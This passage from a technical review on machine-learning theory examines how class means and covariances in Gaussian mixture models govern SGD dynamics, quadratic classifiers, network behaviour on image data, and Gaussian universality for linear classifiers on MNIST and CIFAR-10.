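These measurements pool all the classes, whereas K describes the variation within a class. Pooling adds the spread of the class means to the average within-class covariance. In a ten-class dataset, the means differ in at most nine directions, so pooling can shift the ranking of the eigenvalues by at most nine places. The average within-class covariance must therefore follow nearly the same power law beyond the first few dozen ranks.

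### One pair of equations per direction

For isotropic noise, two numbers, w·μ and ‖w‖², were enough to describe one-pass SGD. With a general K, the rate at which w·μ changes depends on μᵀKw, whose own rate of change depends on μᵀK²w, and so on through higher powers of K. No short list of numbers is therefore enough to describe SGD in this case.

Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi, who released their paper in October 2025 and revised it in July 2026, solve this by following each axis of the ellipsoids separately. Let w_ρ be the weight along axis ρ, and define m_ρ = w_ρμ_ρ and q_ρ = w_ρ². For logistic regression with two equally likely classes and a shared K, their equations are, in the notation used earlier,

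dm_ρ/dt = η(μ_ρ²A − λ_ρBm_ρ)

dq_ρ/dt = 2η(m_ρA − λ_ρBq_ρ) + η²(λ_ρ + μ_ρ²)C/d

As before, t is the number of examples divided by d, and g is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. A, B and C are the averages of g, g(1 − g) and g². They depend only on the score's mean, which is the sum of m_ρ over all axes, and its variance, which is the sum of λ_ρq_ρ over all axes. The axes influence one another only through A, B and C. Axes with equal variance can share a pair of equations.

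The equation for m_ρ explains the order in which a classifier learns. The term with A pushes w_ρ in proportion to μ_ρ, and the term with B pulls it back in proportion to the noise. If training starts at w = 0, there is nothing to pull back at first, so w grows along μ. Each weight then levels off where the two terms balance, at

w_ρ = (A/B) μ_ρ/λ_ρ

This is the linear discriminant, up to its length. Each weight converges in a time of about 1/(ηλ_ρB), so weights converge sooner in noisier directions.

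In the two-dimensional example, the second weight takes 16 times as long to settle as the first. If we assume for simplicity that A and B stay constant and the learning rate is small, then at time 1/(ηB) the first weight has covered 98% of the distance to its final value and the second only 22%. By then the error has fallen from 26.8% to about 19%. At time 4/(ηB) it is 13.7%, close to the optimum of 13.2%.

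### Directions without noise

Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi compare three kinds of noise. In the identity model, every direction has variance 1. In the zero-one model, every direction has variance 0 or 1, and a direction's variance can differ between the two classes. The means differ in at least one direction where neither class varies, so a classifier that used only such directions would never make a mistake. No real dataset looks like this, and they present it as a toy example of noise that is much larger in some directions than in others.

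In their simulations in 1,000 dimensions, the classifier learns in two stages. Its weight vector w first aligns with μ, about as fast as in the identity model, and then turns slowly towards the part of μ that lies in the noiseless directions. If that part accounts for a quarter of the squared length of μ, w ends up 60 degrees from μ.

The equation for m_ρ gives the speed of this second stage. In noiseless directions the pull-back term is zero, so their total overlap m₀ grows at a rate proportional to A. Late in training, nearly all scores are large and g is close to exp(−score), so A shrinks in proportion to exp(−m₀). Then dm₀/dt ∝ exp(−m₀), so m₀ grows as log t. The logistic loss of a large score is also about exp(−score), so the loss falls as 1/t.

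Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi prove this rate for a symmetric case, in which the four combinations of variances each account for a quarter of the directions and a quarter of the squared length of μ. In simulations, the loss fell as about 1/t at every learning rate they tried. The direction of w converges much more slowly. Its distance from the noiseless directions shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring t. The classification error falls faster than the loss, since the mean score grows as log t while its variance stays bounded, so Φ(−w·μ/√(wᵀKw)) eventually falls below any power of 1/t.

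The proof assumes that the ratio A/B stays bounded during training. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi support this assumption with simulations and a heuristic argument but do not prove it. In their simulations, the ratio approached 1 in the zero-one model and usually 2 or more in the identity model. Without the assumption, they still prove that the overlap with the noiseless directions grows at least as fast as log t.

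### When quiet directions are enough

The power-law model lies between these two extremes. All directions have some noise, but many have very little. With the directions numbered from the quietest (ρ = 1) to the noisiest (ρ = d),

λ_ρ = (ρ/d)^α and μ_ρ² = (1/d)(ρ/d)^β

The exponent α sets how many directions have low variance. A fraction ε^(1/α) of all directions have variance below ε, so a larger α means more of them. The exponent β sets how much of the difference between the means lies in those low-variance directions. At β = 0 the difference is spread equally over all directions, and as β grows, more of it lies in the high-variance ones.

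The lowest possible error depends on the sum of μ_ρ²/λ_ρ, which here is the average of (ρ/d)^(β−α) over all directions. If α < β + 1, this average approaches 1/(β − α + 1) as the dimension grows, so the lowest possible error stays above zero. If α ≥ β + 1, enough directions have low noise that the average grows without limit and the lowest possible error goes to zero.

Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi show that SGD changes its behaviour at the same point. Their results assume equally likely classes with the same covariance and a start at w = 0:

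| Noise | Behaviour late in training | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | w·μ and wᵀKw stay bounded | A/B stays bounded |
| Power law, α < β + 1 | w·μ and wᵀKw stay bounded | A/B stays bounded |
| Power law, α ≥ β + 1 | w·μ grows without limit | None |
| Power law, α ≥ β + 1 | Loss falls as a power of t | A/B stays below 2 by a fixed margin |

In the first two rows, the loss also stays above a positive constant, and proving this requires no assumption about A/B. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69), so the average loss cannot fall below 0.69 times the lowest possible error rate. For the identity model, there is also a proof that avoids the assumption altogether, but it covers only small learning rates and ‖μ‖ up to 0.25, where even the best classifier gets about 40% of examples wrong.

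The result in the last row is the least certain because it requires A/B to stay below 2, not just bounded. The evidence for this is that the ratio settled between 1 and 2 in simulations of the power-law model. The third row shows that SGD exploits the low-noise directions whether or not A/B stays below 2. But the growth it guarantees is very slow, at least (log t)^(1−(1+β)/α) when α > β + 1, and only log log t at the transition.

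Simulations with d = 1,000 and α = 1.2 show both regimes. With β = 1.2, the sum of μ_ρ²/λ_ρ is 1, the lowest possible error is 15.9%, and the loss quickly levelled off. With β = 0, the sum is about 17, the lowest possible error is about 0.002%, and the loss kept falling slowly. That loss can't reach zero at d = 1,000 because every direction has some noise. The power-law decay applies in the limit of infinite dimension.

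More quiet directions lower the best possible error but slow learning. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi saw the same slowdown outside logistic regression when they trained linear models on mixtures of 5 to 100 classes, using the squared loss and labels that depended linearly on the input. The loss fell faster with α = 0.5 than with α = 1.3. Their equations predicted the loss well even for 100 classes in 100 dimensions, which is more classes than the theorem allows.

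### Two-layer networks after one gradient step

A linear classifier can only reweight directions, but in a network with a hidden layer, the variance of the inputs also affects how nonlinear a function the network can learn. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, studied this with a simplified form of training. They take a single gradient step on the first layer, with learning rate η, and then fit the second layer on fresh data by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). They work in the proportional limit, where the number of neurons, the input dimension and the number of samples all grow at the same rate.

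Their inputs come from a Gaussian mixture in which every cluster has mean zero, and each cluster's covariance is the identity plus a few directions of larger variance. They measure the spread of the data by ‖Σ‖, the largest variance of the whole mixture in any direction. What matters in their theorem is the product of spread and learning rate, which they let grow as a power of the dimension, η‖Σ‖ ~ d^r. In the limit, the network has the same training and test error as one whose activation function is a polynomial plus random noise, and r determines the degree of that polynomial:

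| r | Degree of the equivalent polynomial |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 2 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | 3 |
| 3/4 to 4/5 | 4 |

The pattern continues, and the degree grows without limit as r approaches 1.

This happens because the gradient step changes all neurons in nearly the same way, adding to each a multiple of one vector, the label-weighted average of the inputs. Each neuron's input then has a random part of ordinary size and a structured part of size about d^(r−1), which comes from this vector and the high-variance directions. If we expand the activation function in powers of the structured part, the term of order l has size d^(−l(1−r)). It stops affecting the error once this size is smaller than 1/d, which means l > 1/(1 − r). When r < 1/2, only the linear term remains, so the hidden layer's nonlinearity adds only noise.

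A larger spread and a larger learning rate therefore have the same effect on the degree but different effects on the error. In simulations with d = 1,000 and r just below 3/4, the test error rose when Demir and Doğan kept the product fixed but shifted its growth from the spread to the learning rate.

Variance is noise in linear classification, but it helped in these simulations because the label was a function of the input's position along one direction, so variance could carry information about the label. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) reports a similar benefit for SGD on a regression problem, where learning was much faster when the direction that determined the label had seven times the variance of the others. A high-variance direction that is irrelevant to the label can instead misdirect gradient descent, as *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven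 Misalignment* (2026) showed for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements whose signs are missing.

Demir and Doğan also tested the polynomial equivalence on pictures of clothing from a generative network trained on Fashion-MNIST. They subtracted the mean of each class, rescaled the inputs and added noise, so that the covariances took the form the theory requires. On two tasks, T-shirts against trousers and sandals against ankle boots, the network and its polynomial equivalent had nearly the same test error. The experiment used r = 1, which the theorem excludes. But the result is weak evidence about unmodified photographs, because the preprocessing removed the class means, which carry much of the information in real images, and replaced the gradual decay of image eigenvalues with a few large ones above a flat floor.

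### What this predicts for images

A linear classifier trained on images should start close to the difference of the class means and then turn towards the linear discriminant. Its weights on broad patterns of light and dark should settle first, and those on fine contrasts last. The equations predict that, near the end of training, the time a direction needs is inversely proportional to its variance, so on the CIFAR-10 fit the 200th direction takes about 50 times as long as the 11th. A classifier whose training stops early will therefore make little use of fine detail, even where that detail separates the classes well. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi tested the two stages and the transition on synthetic data, not on images.

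Their general equations allow any covariance whose largest eigenvalue stays bounded, but their power-law model has a different shape from an image spectrum. They number eigenvalues from the smallest, so α is not comparable to the CIFAR-10 exponent of 1.35, which is based on numbering them from the largest. With α = 1.2 and d = 3,072, the variance falls by only 7% from the 11th largest direction to the 200th, whereas in CIFAR-10 it falls 50-fold.

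The condition behind the transition does carry over, because it depends only on whether the sum of μ_ρ²/λ_ρ stays bounded as directions are added. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1.35) and the squared components of the mean difference fall as i^(−c), where i is the rank from the largest. The sum stays bounded only if c is greater than 2.35. Otherwise, a linear classifier could approach zero error on the matching Gaussian mixture as image resolution increases. The measured spectra don't determine c, because they describe the noise and not the class means. Low-noise directions help only if the class means differ along them. The corner pixels of MNIST, for example, are black in every training image, so they have no noise but don't help distinguish the digits.

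If there are fewer training images than dimensions, there is generally a direction in which the training set has no noise, because all the training images of one class share a single value and all those of the other class share a different one. Repeated passes over the data, unlike one-pass SGD, can then drive the training loss towards zero, as in the zero-one model, even though new images do vary in that direction.

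There is more direct evidence that image covariances affect what happens inside a network. Paquette and colleagues proved that for Gaussian inputs with a power-law covariance, a random layer with a polynomial activation function preserves the exponent, apart from logarithmic corrections. They then measured the covariance spectrum of CIFAR-10 at every layer of three kinds of networks, before and after training, and found that it was always close to a power law. After training, the exponent at the last layer was between −1.40 and −1.53, slightly steeper than the −1.35 of the images themselves. The later layers therefore also learn from strongly anisotropic inputs.

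Paquette and colleagues also passed CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian data with the same covariance through the same random layer. With ReLU, the eigenvalues of the two outputs agreed to within a few percent. With an activation function that cubes its input, the eigenvalues of the real images' output were up to 30% larger, because the covariance of cubed values depends on higher cumulants.

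## What happens when classes differ in covariance but not in mean?

The linear discriminant relies on a difference in means, so it cannot separate two classes with the same mean, as in the XOR mixture. The classes can still be easy to tell apart, but only with a nonlinear rule, for example one that measures how far an input lies from the shared mean in different directions. In high dimensions, a nonlinear rule can exploit even a small difference in covariance.

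### The quadratic rule

Take two equally likely classes, A and B, with mean zero and covariances K_A and K_B. Up to a constant that both classes share, the log density of class A at x is −½ xᵀK_A⁻¹x − ½ log|K_A|, where |K| is the determinant, the product of the variances along the axes of the ellipsoid. Subtracting the same expression for class B gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of A:

β(x) = ½ xᵀ(K_B⁻¹ − K_A⁻¹)x + ½ log(|K_B| / |K_A|)

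The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns x to class A when β(x) is positive. Because β(x) has no term linear in x, x and −x always get the same label.

A linear classifier does badly here. Its score w·x has mean zero in both classes for every w, and only the spread differs. With the threshold at zero, the classifier misclassifies exactly half the points. Moving the threshold helps a little, because a large score is more likely to come from the class with the larger spread. But half of that class's scores are negative, so the error cannot fall below 25%.

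Training doesn't find even this small advantage. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing chosen information from data, proves that when all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant one, for any convex loss. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Equal class means give equal average scores, so a predictor that always outputs that average does at least as well. Logistic regression on unlimited data from these two classes therefore ends at w = 0. The shifted threshold can still make fewer mistakes than a constant predictor because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss.

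### Why dimension helps

Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 in class A and 1.2 in class B, independently of the others. The quadratic rule then depends only on the squared length ‖x‖², and it chooses B when

‖x‖² > d log(1.2) / (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 1.094 d

The squared length is a sum of d independent terms, so for large d it is nearly Gaussian. In a class with variance v, its mean is vd and its standard deviation is v√(2d). The gap between the two classes therefore grows in proportion to d, while the fluctuations grow only as √d. If the variances are 1 and v, the error is about

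Φ(−((v − 1)/(v + 1)) √(d/2))

| Dimension | v = 1.02 | v = 1.1 | v = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 14% | 2.1% |
| 3,072 | 35% | 3.1% | 0.02% |

For v = 1.2, the best linear classifier has an error of 48.9% in every dimension, because it looks at only one direction.

The errors are the same as in the example even when the coordinates are correlated, provided K_B = 1.2 K_A, because xᵀK_A⁻¹x then has the same distribution as ‖x‖² in the example. Computing it requires K_A, to rescale each direction by its variance. Using ‖x‖² instead works poorly on image-like data because a few high-variance directions dominate the sum. If all 3,072 variances followed the i^(−1.35) power law fitted to CIFAR-10, ‖x‖² would fluctuate as much as a sum over eight or nine independent coordinates, and its error would be above 40%.

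### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Two covariances can differ in their eigenvalues or in their eigenvectors (the directions of the axes). Cohen and colleagues asked in 2024 which of the two matters more. They used the average of β over class A, which measures how strongly a typical input from A favours the correct answer:

½ [Tr(K_B⁻¹K_A) − d − log(|K_A| / |K_B|)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

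In one model, the eigenvalue of rank i falls as i^(−1−α), and the classes either share eigenvectors but differ in α, or share eigenvalues but have axes that differ by a random rotation. For d = 100, changing α from 0.5 to 0.2 gives average log-odds of about 22, while a random rotation at α = 0.5 gives about 440. The rotation has a larger effect because it turns some of class A's highest-variance directions into directions where class B hardly varies, and a large deviation there is nearly impossible under B. As d grows, the effect of a rotation grows as d^(1+α), faster than the effect of a change in exponent smaller than α.

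The leading eigenvectors of most image classes are broad patterns of light and dark, so they have much in common. A model that treats classes as random rotations of one another therefore probably exaggerates how much their eigenvectors differ. However, Cohen and colleagues found that the eigenvalues barely differ between classes in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so the eigenvalues give a classifier little to use.

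### Networks that learn the rule

A small network can compute the quadratic rule exactly. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, so the output is

Σᵢ vᵢ (wᵢ·x)² + b

The network matches β when the wᵢ are the eigenvectors of K_B⁻¹ − K_A⁻¹, each vᵢ is half the corresponding eigenvalue, and b is the constant term. This generally takes one hidden neuron per dimension. A network without nonlinearities can't match β at any depth, because it computes a linear function.

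Cohen and colleagues trained such a network with 100 hidden neurons on 100-dimensional data. When the classes shared eigenvectors and had exponents of 0.2 and 0.3, the network reached 91.1% test accuracy with 200,000 samples. Under the normal approximation, the best possible accuracy is about 91%, so the network was nearly optimal. When the classes shared eigenvalues but had different random eigenvectors, it reached 99.9% with 100,000 samples.

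Cohen and colleagues also suggest why training finds the rule. Under certain conditions, gradient descent with tiny steps on the logistic loss has been proved to converge to a solution whose weights are a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples closest to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues assume that in high dimensions every training example is among the closest and contributes equally. When they solved the resulting equations numerically, the solution approximated the optimal rule, and did so better with more hidden neurons. Their assumption is a guess, and they note that it ignores how the contributions depend on the ratio of dimensions to samples.

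### The flip test

The formula for β predicts that if a covariance combines the eigenvectors of one class with the eigenvalues of another, the classifier should usually go by the eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues checked this on data built from real images, using what they call a flip test. On Gaussian clones it works as follows:

1. Take class 0 of a dataset (airplanes in CIFAR-10, T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST) and another class, compute the covariance of each, and split it into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, ordered by rank.
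2. Draw synthetic samples from two zero-mean Gaussians with these covariances, and train a network to tell them apart.
3. Build a hybrid covariance. Its eigenvectors come from class 0 up to some rank and from the other class after it, and its eigenvalues are mixed in the same way with a separate cutoff.
4. Draw samples from the hybrid Gaussian and record which class the network assigns them to.
5. Move the cutoffs until the decision flips.

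They used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. When the hybrid had all of class 0's eigenvectors and all of the other class's eigenvalues, the networks still classified it as class 0. When they kept class 0's eigenvalues and replaced its eigenvectors, the decision flipped after about a hundred replacements, with the exact number depending on the network. The optimal rule, which they could calculate reliably only for CIFAR-10, needed more replacements than the networks did.

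In the real-image experiments, the networks trained on unaltered photographs and were tested on recoloured images. Recolouring first whitens an image by expressing it in the eigenvectors of its own class and dividing each component by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the components by the standard deviations of the target covariance and places them along the target's eigenvectors. The decision again followed the eigenvectors rather than the eigenvalues, and it flipped at points close to those for the clones, especially for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Whenever class 0 images received all of another class's eigenvectors, the network assigned them to that class. Adding the real class means back made no qualitative difference.

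The result on clones is more secure than the one on recolouring, because a clone has no structure beyond its covariance. Recolouring a photograph gives it the intended covariance but also changes all of its higher cumulants in uncontrolled ways. A recoloured airplane loses the edges and textures of an airplane without gaining those of a truck. In a test with only two possible answers, a network may answer "truck" just because it no longer recognises an airplane. Recolouring towards a basis that belongs to neither class would be a useful control. Cohen and colleagues leave open how important the higher moments are compared with the covariance.

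The construction of the hybrids also has a weakness, because eigenvectors from two different classes are not exactly perpendicular. If they overlap much, the hybrid covariance does not have the intended eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Cohen and colleagues measured the departure from a perpendicular basis as at most about 0.018 and considered this small. But on the same measure, a basis made from halves of two unrelated random bases would score about 0.025 in 784 dimensions and 0.013 in 3,072, so a value of 0.018 doesn't show that the overlaps are negligible.

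The samples were also small, with 1,280 images per class in each synthetic dataset, a fifth of them set aside for validation. The theory assumes that the covariances are known almost exactly, which the paper estimates would take many more than d² samples, where d is the number of pixels. Greyscale CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, so d² is about a million, far more than the dataset can supply. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, however, the flipping point stopped changing once the number of samples used to estimate the covariances passed a certain level. This suggests that the main finding doesn't depend on exact covariances.

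### Removing the differences from real images

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, later edited the training images in CIFAR-10, Street View House Numbers and CIFARNet, another set of labelled photographs, so that all classes had the same mean. They used the method from *LEACE*, which makes the smallest change needed, and the edited images were still easy to recognise. For every dataset and architecture, networks learned more slowly from the edited images and ended with a higher loss. Making the networks wider did not remove the effect. Class means therefore help networks learn from real images, even though nonlinear networks can also use other information.

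Quirke and Belrose then made the class covariances equal as well. They generalized the theorem about linear predictors by proving that if all moments up to order N are the same in every class, no polynomial of degree N in the pixel values beats a constant prediction. A quadratic rule therefore can't beat a constant prediction when the classes have equal means and covariances. Simple feedforward networks generally learned even more slowly, as one would expect if they had been using the differences in covariance.

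Two more modern architectures, Swin Transformer V2 and ConvNeXt V2, instead learned slowly for about 16 epochs (passes over the training data), and then their loss fell sharply, ending lower than on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. To equalise the covariances, they had to apply a different linear transformation to each class. Each pixel value is between 0 and 255, so the original images lie in a cube, and each transformation turns that cube into a differently slanted box. The transformed classes have the same mean and covariance but different higher-order statistics, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise each class's box.

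Recolouring in the flip test also applies a different linear transformation to each class. The networks in that test were trained on unaltered photographs, so they could not have learned to recognise the boxes. But backfiring shows that class-dependent linear transformations can leave strong traces in the higher-order statistics, even when the covariance is exactly as intended.

### What theory guarantees for deep networks

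Zhou and Huo (2024), in *Classification of Data Generated by Gaussian Mixture Models Using Deep ReLU Networks*, bound the error of a deep network on a much wider range of mixtures. Each of the two classes may consist of any number of Gaussian clouds, with any means and any covariances that have some variance in every direction. The optimal rule then depends on the sign of D(x), the difference between the two classes' densities, each weighted by how common the class is. With n training examples, the network's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

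C (log n)⁴ n^(−(q+1)/(q+2))

with high probability. The exponent q describes how rarely an input is ambiguous: the probability that |D(x)| is below t must shrink at least as fast as t^q. At q = 0 the bound falls roughly as n^(−1/2), and for very large q it would approach 1/n. For Gaussian mixtures q can't exceed 1, because |D(x)| is also tiny far away from all the clouds, and a point lands there with a probability that shrinks no faster than about t. The bound therefore never falls faster than about n^(−2/3).

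Zhou and Huo describe this rate as independent of the dimension, and conclude that networks can overcome the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the number of examples needed as dimensions are added. The exponent of n does not depend on d, whereas in earlier bounds for more general data it shrank towards zero as d grew. But the constant C depends very strongly on d. One term in the proof is at least 2^d/n, whatever the covariances are. For d = 3,072, this term alone exceeds 1 until n reaches about 10^925, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. This weakness of the bound does not imply that the problem is hard. In the example with variances 1 and 1.2, the lowest possible error falls as dimensions are added.

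The bound also concerns an unusual network designed by Zhou and Huo. The network cuts off inputs far from the origin, computes the quadratic form of each cloud with blocks that approximate multiplication, and combines powers of the results to approximate the Gaussian densities. Zhou and Huo assume that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether gradient descent would find a good solution, or how many examples an ordinary network such as ResNet-18 needs.

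### Shared errors without image content

Several networks can misclassify the same images even when the images contain no objects, so shared errors on photographs do not by themselves show that the networks have learned to see objects in the same way. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, found such shared errors on 100 classes of coloured noise, in which every pixel value is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 128. The standard deviation is 1 in class 1, 2 in class 2 and so on up to 100, so only the variance distinguishes the classes. Each class had 20,000 training images.

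They measured agreement with error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent networks with the same accuracies. On ImageNet, networks that were about 69% accurate had a κ of around 0.7, which corresponds to agreement on about 87% of images, compared with 57% by chance. Differences in architecture, optimiser, initial weights or the order of the training data had little effect.

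The agreement came largely from images that all the networks got right or all got wrong. All 13 networks correctly classified the same 48.2% of the ImageNet validation images and misclassified the same 14.3%. If every image were equally hard and the networks made independent errors, all 13 would be right on less than 1% of images and all wrong on almost none. CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the noise classes gave similarly high values of κ and a similar excess of images that all networks got right or all got wrong.

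For the noise classes, the best classifier is a quadratic rule that measures the total squared deviation of the pixels from 128. Variance differs by a factor of 4 between classes 1 and 2, but by only 2% between classes 99 and 100. For images with 3,072 pixel values, the optimal rule would practically never confuse classes 1 and 2, would confuse classes 10 and 11 about once in 10,000 images, and would confuse classes 99 and 100 about 35% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between neighbouring classes predicted each class's accuracy very well. Some images of class 99 happen to have a spread more typical of class 100, and any network close to the optimal rule will get those same images wrong.

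A high κ can therefore arise just because some examples are harder than others, so it isn't evidence that networks rely on the same shapes, textures or objects. The noise experiment also doesn't show that networks classify photographs by their variance, since many kinds of data have both easy and hard examples.

Meding and colleagues needed other experiments to link the agreement on ImageNet to particular images. When they removed the images that all networks got right or all got wrong, κ fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They also showed nine people pairs of images, each with one that every network had classified correctly and one that every network had misclassified. The participants picked the harder image 81% of the time. In a follow-up, the hard images more often contained several kinds of object, had no clear main subject or showed things in an unusual way. None of these properties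 can explain why a noise image is hard.

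## When does a linear classifier make the same errors on images as on a matching Gaussian mixture?

A linear classifier often makes about as many errors on images as on a matching Gaussian mixture. The agreement is close for some tasks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not for others. It also depends on whether one compares training losses, squared errors or numbers of mistakes.

### Why weighted sums look Gaussian

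Within each class, the mean and variance of a linear score w·x depend only on the class mean and covariance, so they are the same for the images and for a Gaussian mixture with matching class means and covariances. Only the shape of the score's distribution can differ. If the image scores in each class are also nearly Gaussian, the classifier has nearly the same error rate on both datasets.

The central limit theorem gives a reason to expect this. The black-and-white pixel from earlier, which is white in a tenth of the images, has variance 0.09 and third cumulant 0.072, so its skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) is 2.67. Cumulants of independent variables add, so the sum of d independent pixels like this one has variance 0.09d, third cumulant 0.072d and skewness 2.67/√d. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the skewness is only 0.095.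 This sum falls more than two standard deviations below its mean in about 2.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a Gaussian score.

The sum is less Gaussian if a few weights dominate. A classifier that uses a single pixel has a score as skewed as that pixel. Correlations between pixels have a similar effect. If the 784 pixels formed 49 blocks of 16 and all the pixels in a block always had the same value, the sum would have only 49 independent terms and a skewness of 0.38. Neighbouring pixels in real images vary together, so the theorem applies less well than it would to 784 independent pixels.

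### A theorem with a condition

Gaussian universality requires more than Gaussian scores for one fixed classifier, because the trained weights depend on the data. Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, proved a version for data with a fixed number of clusters. The inputs in each cluster need not be Gaussian, and the label may depend on the cluster in any way. The matching Gaussian mixture has the same probability, mean and covariance for each cluster as the original data.

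The crucial condition is a central limit theorem within each cluster. Let x be a real input and g an input from the matching mixture. For every function φ with bounded slope, the difference

E[φ(w·x) | c] − E[φ(w·g) | c]

must go to zero in the proportional limit, even for the worst choice of w among the weights that training may select. For weights chosen at random, this is easy to believe. The condition is much stronger because it also covers weights that an algorithm has picked to exploit the data.

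The fitted weights depend on the training examples, so this condition cannot be applied directly to the scores of those examples as if they were fresh inputs. Dandi and colleagues handle this by continuously transforming the real training set into the Gaussian one and showing that, in the limit, the minimum training loss stays the same throughout. This part of the theorem does not require a convex loss.

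To show that the test errors match, Dandi and colleagues add a small multiple of the test error to the training objective. The minimum of this objective changes with the multiple at a rate equal to the test error, so if the minima for the data and the matching mixture agree for all small multiples, the test errors agree too. The argument also assumes that the minimum changes smoothly in the limit and that all minimisers have the same test error. For convex losses and diagonal covariances, they also prove that the trained weights have the same overall distribution in both cases.

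The theorem gives sufficient conditions for universality, but nobody has proved that photographs satisfy the central one. Dandi and colleagues proved that this condition holds for random features of a Gaussian mixture, assuming a smooth activation function and a cap on the size of each weight. The cap shrinks as the number of features grows, which rules out classifiers that rely on a few features.

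### The test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

In 2021, Loureiro and colleagues had already made the comparison on real images. They trained logistic regression, with a penalty of strength λ on the squared length of w, to separate even from odd digits in MNIST (λ = 0.05) and clothes from accessories in Fashion-MNIST (λ = 1). For each training-set size, they compared three results:

- the training loss and test error on the real images
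- the same quantities for a classifier trained on the Gaussian clone, with one Gaussian per group
- the values that their equations predict from the measured means and covariances, with no parameters adjusted to fit the curves

The equations' predictions matched the results on the clone, which shows that a theory for infinitely many dimensions is accurate at 784. Training loss and test error on the real images also followed the predicted curves closely. They still did when the classifier received random features of the images instead of pixels, at several ratios of features to pixels. Loureiro and colleagues judged the agreement by eye from plotted curves and gave no numerical measure of the remaining gaps.

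The match was worse when the task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with λ = 0.1. A mixture of two Gaussians, one for each group of five digits, gave curves with roughly the same shape as the real ones but visibly apart from them. A mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, gave lower curves that were closer to the real data. The scores in each group can have up to five peaks in the ten-Gaussian model, one per digit, but only one in the two-Gaussian model.

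Loureiro and colleagues tested a mixture of four Gaussian clouds at the corners of a square, with centres at (±1, ±1) in the first two coordinates and variance 0.5 in every direction. They compared it with a mixture of two Gaussians, one per class, that had the same class means and covariances. When the labels split the square into left and right halves, both mixtures gave the same error, because the two clouds in each class have the same mean along the left-right axis, which separates the classes. When diagonally opposite clouds shared a label, as in the XOR mixture, the results differed significantly.

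Suppose a classifier projects the points onto the diagonal through the two clouds of one class and uses the best threshold. By direct calculation, it misclassifies 36% of the points from the four clouds, but 41% of those from the two matching Gaussians. The error rates differ because that class's scores have two separate peaks in the four-cloud data, and the threshold can isolate one of them, while the scores from its matching Gaussian have a single broad peak.

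The best penalty strength λ also depends on the covariances. With a very strong penalty, logistic regression becomes the averaging classifier, except for the length of w. That classifier is optimal for equally common isotropic clouds, and Loureiro and colleagues found that the error on such clouds approached its lowest possible value as λ grew. With the covariances of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, the best λ was finite, as it usually is in practice.

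These comparisons provide little evidence about weak penalties. When Loureiro and colleagues used covariances from real data with small λ, the equations could produce spurious solutions in which a quantity that must be positive was negative.

### Squared error is easier to match than mistakes

Earlier in 2021, in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues had tried a simpler model with one Gaussian for the whole dataset. A "teacher" produces each label by applying a fixed function to a weighted sum of the input's features, and the classifier, or "student", has to learn this rule from examples.

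The model predicted the squared error of ridge regression well when the task was to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, whether the regression used raw pixels, random features, a kernel or the scattering transform (a fixed set of wavelet filters). It also located the peak in test error that occurs when the number of samples is close to the number of features. For a task on Fashion-MNIST, it predicted the squared error of ridge regression on the features of a trained network.

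Squared error is a special case because, for any weights w,

E[(y − w·x)²] = E[y²] − 2w·E[yx] + wᵀE[xxᵀ]w

The right-hand side contains only averages of products of two quantities, so a Gaussian with the same averages gives exactly the same squared error for the same w. The fitted weights depend on the training set only through the same kinds of averages, taken over that set. Random matrix theory shows that in high dimensions the relevant properties of these sample averages are the same for a broad class of distributions.

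The number of mistakes depends on more than these averages. Let s = y w·x, which is negative when the classifier is wrong, and suppose s has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8, so the average squared error is 0.64. If s is Gaussian, the classifier is wrong on 10.6% of inputs. If s is either 0.2 or 1.8, with equal probability, the classifier is never wrong.

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues saw this difference on the Fashion-MNIST task, where the model predicted the squared error but clearly mispredicted the share of mistakes. It also failed for logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and other objects. The scores of a classifier trained on 2,048 of these images deviated from the predicted distribution, especially in the tails.

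The same theory worked for CIFAR-like images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to turn random noise into realistic pictures. But the photographs kept their real labels, while a neural network labelled the generated images, so the comparison can't show how much of the failure came from the photographs and how much from their labels.

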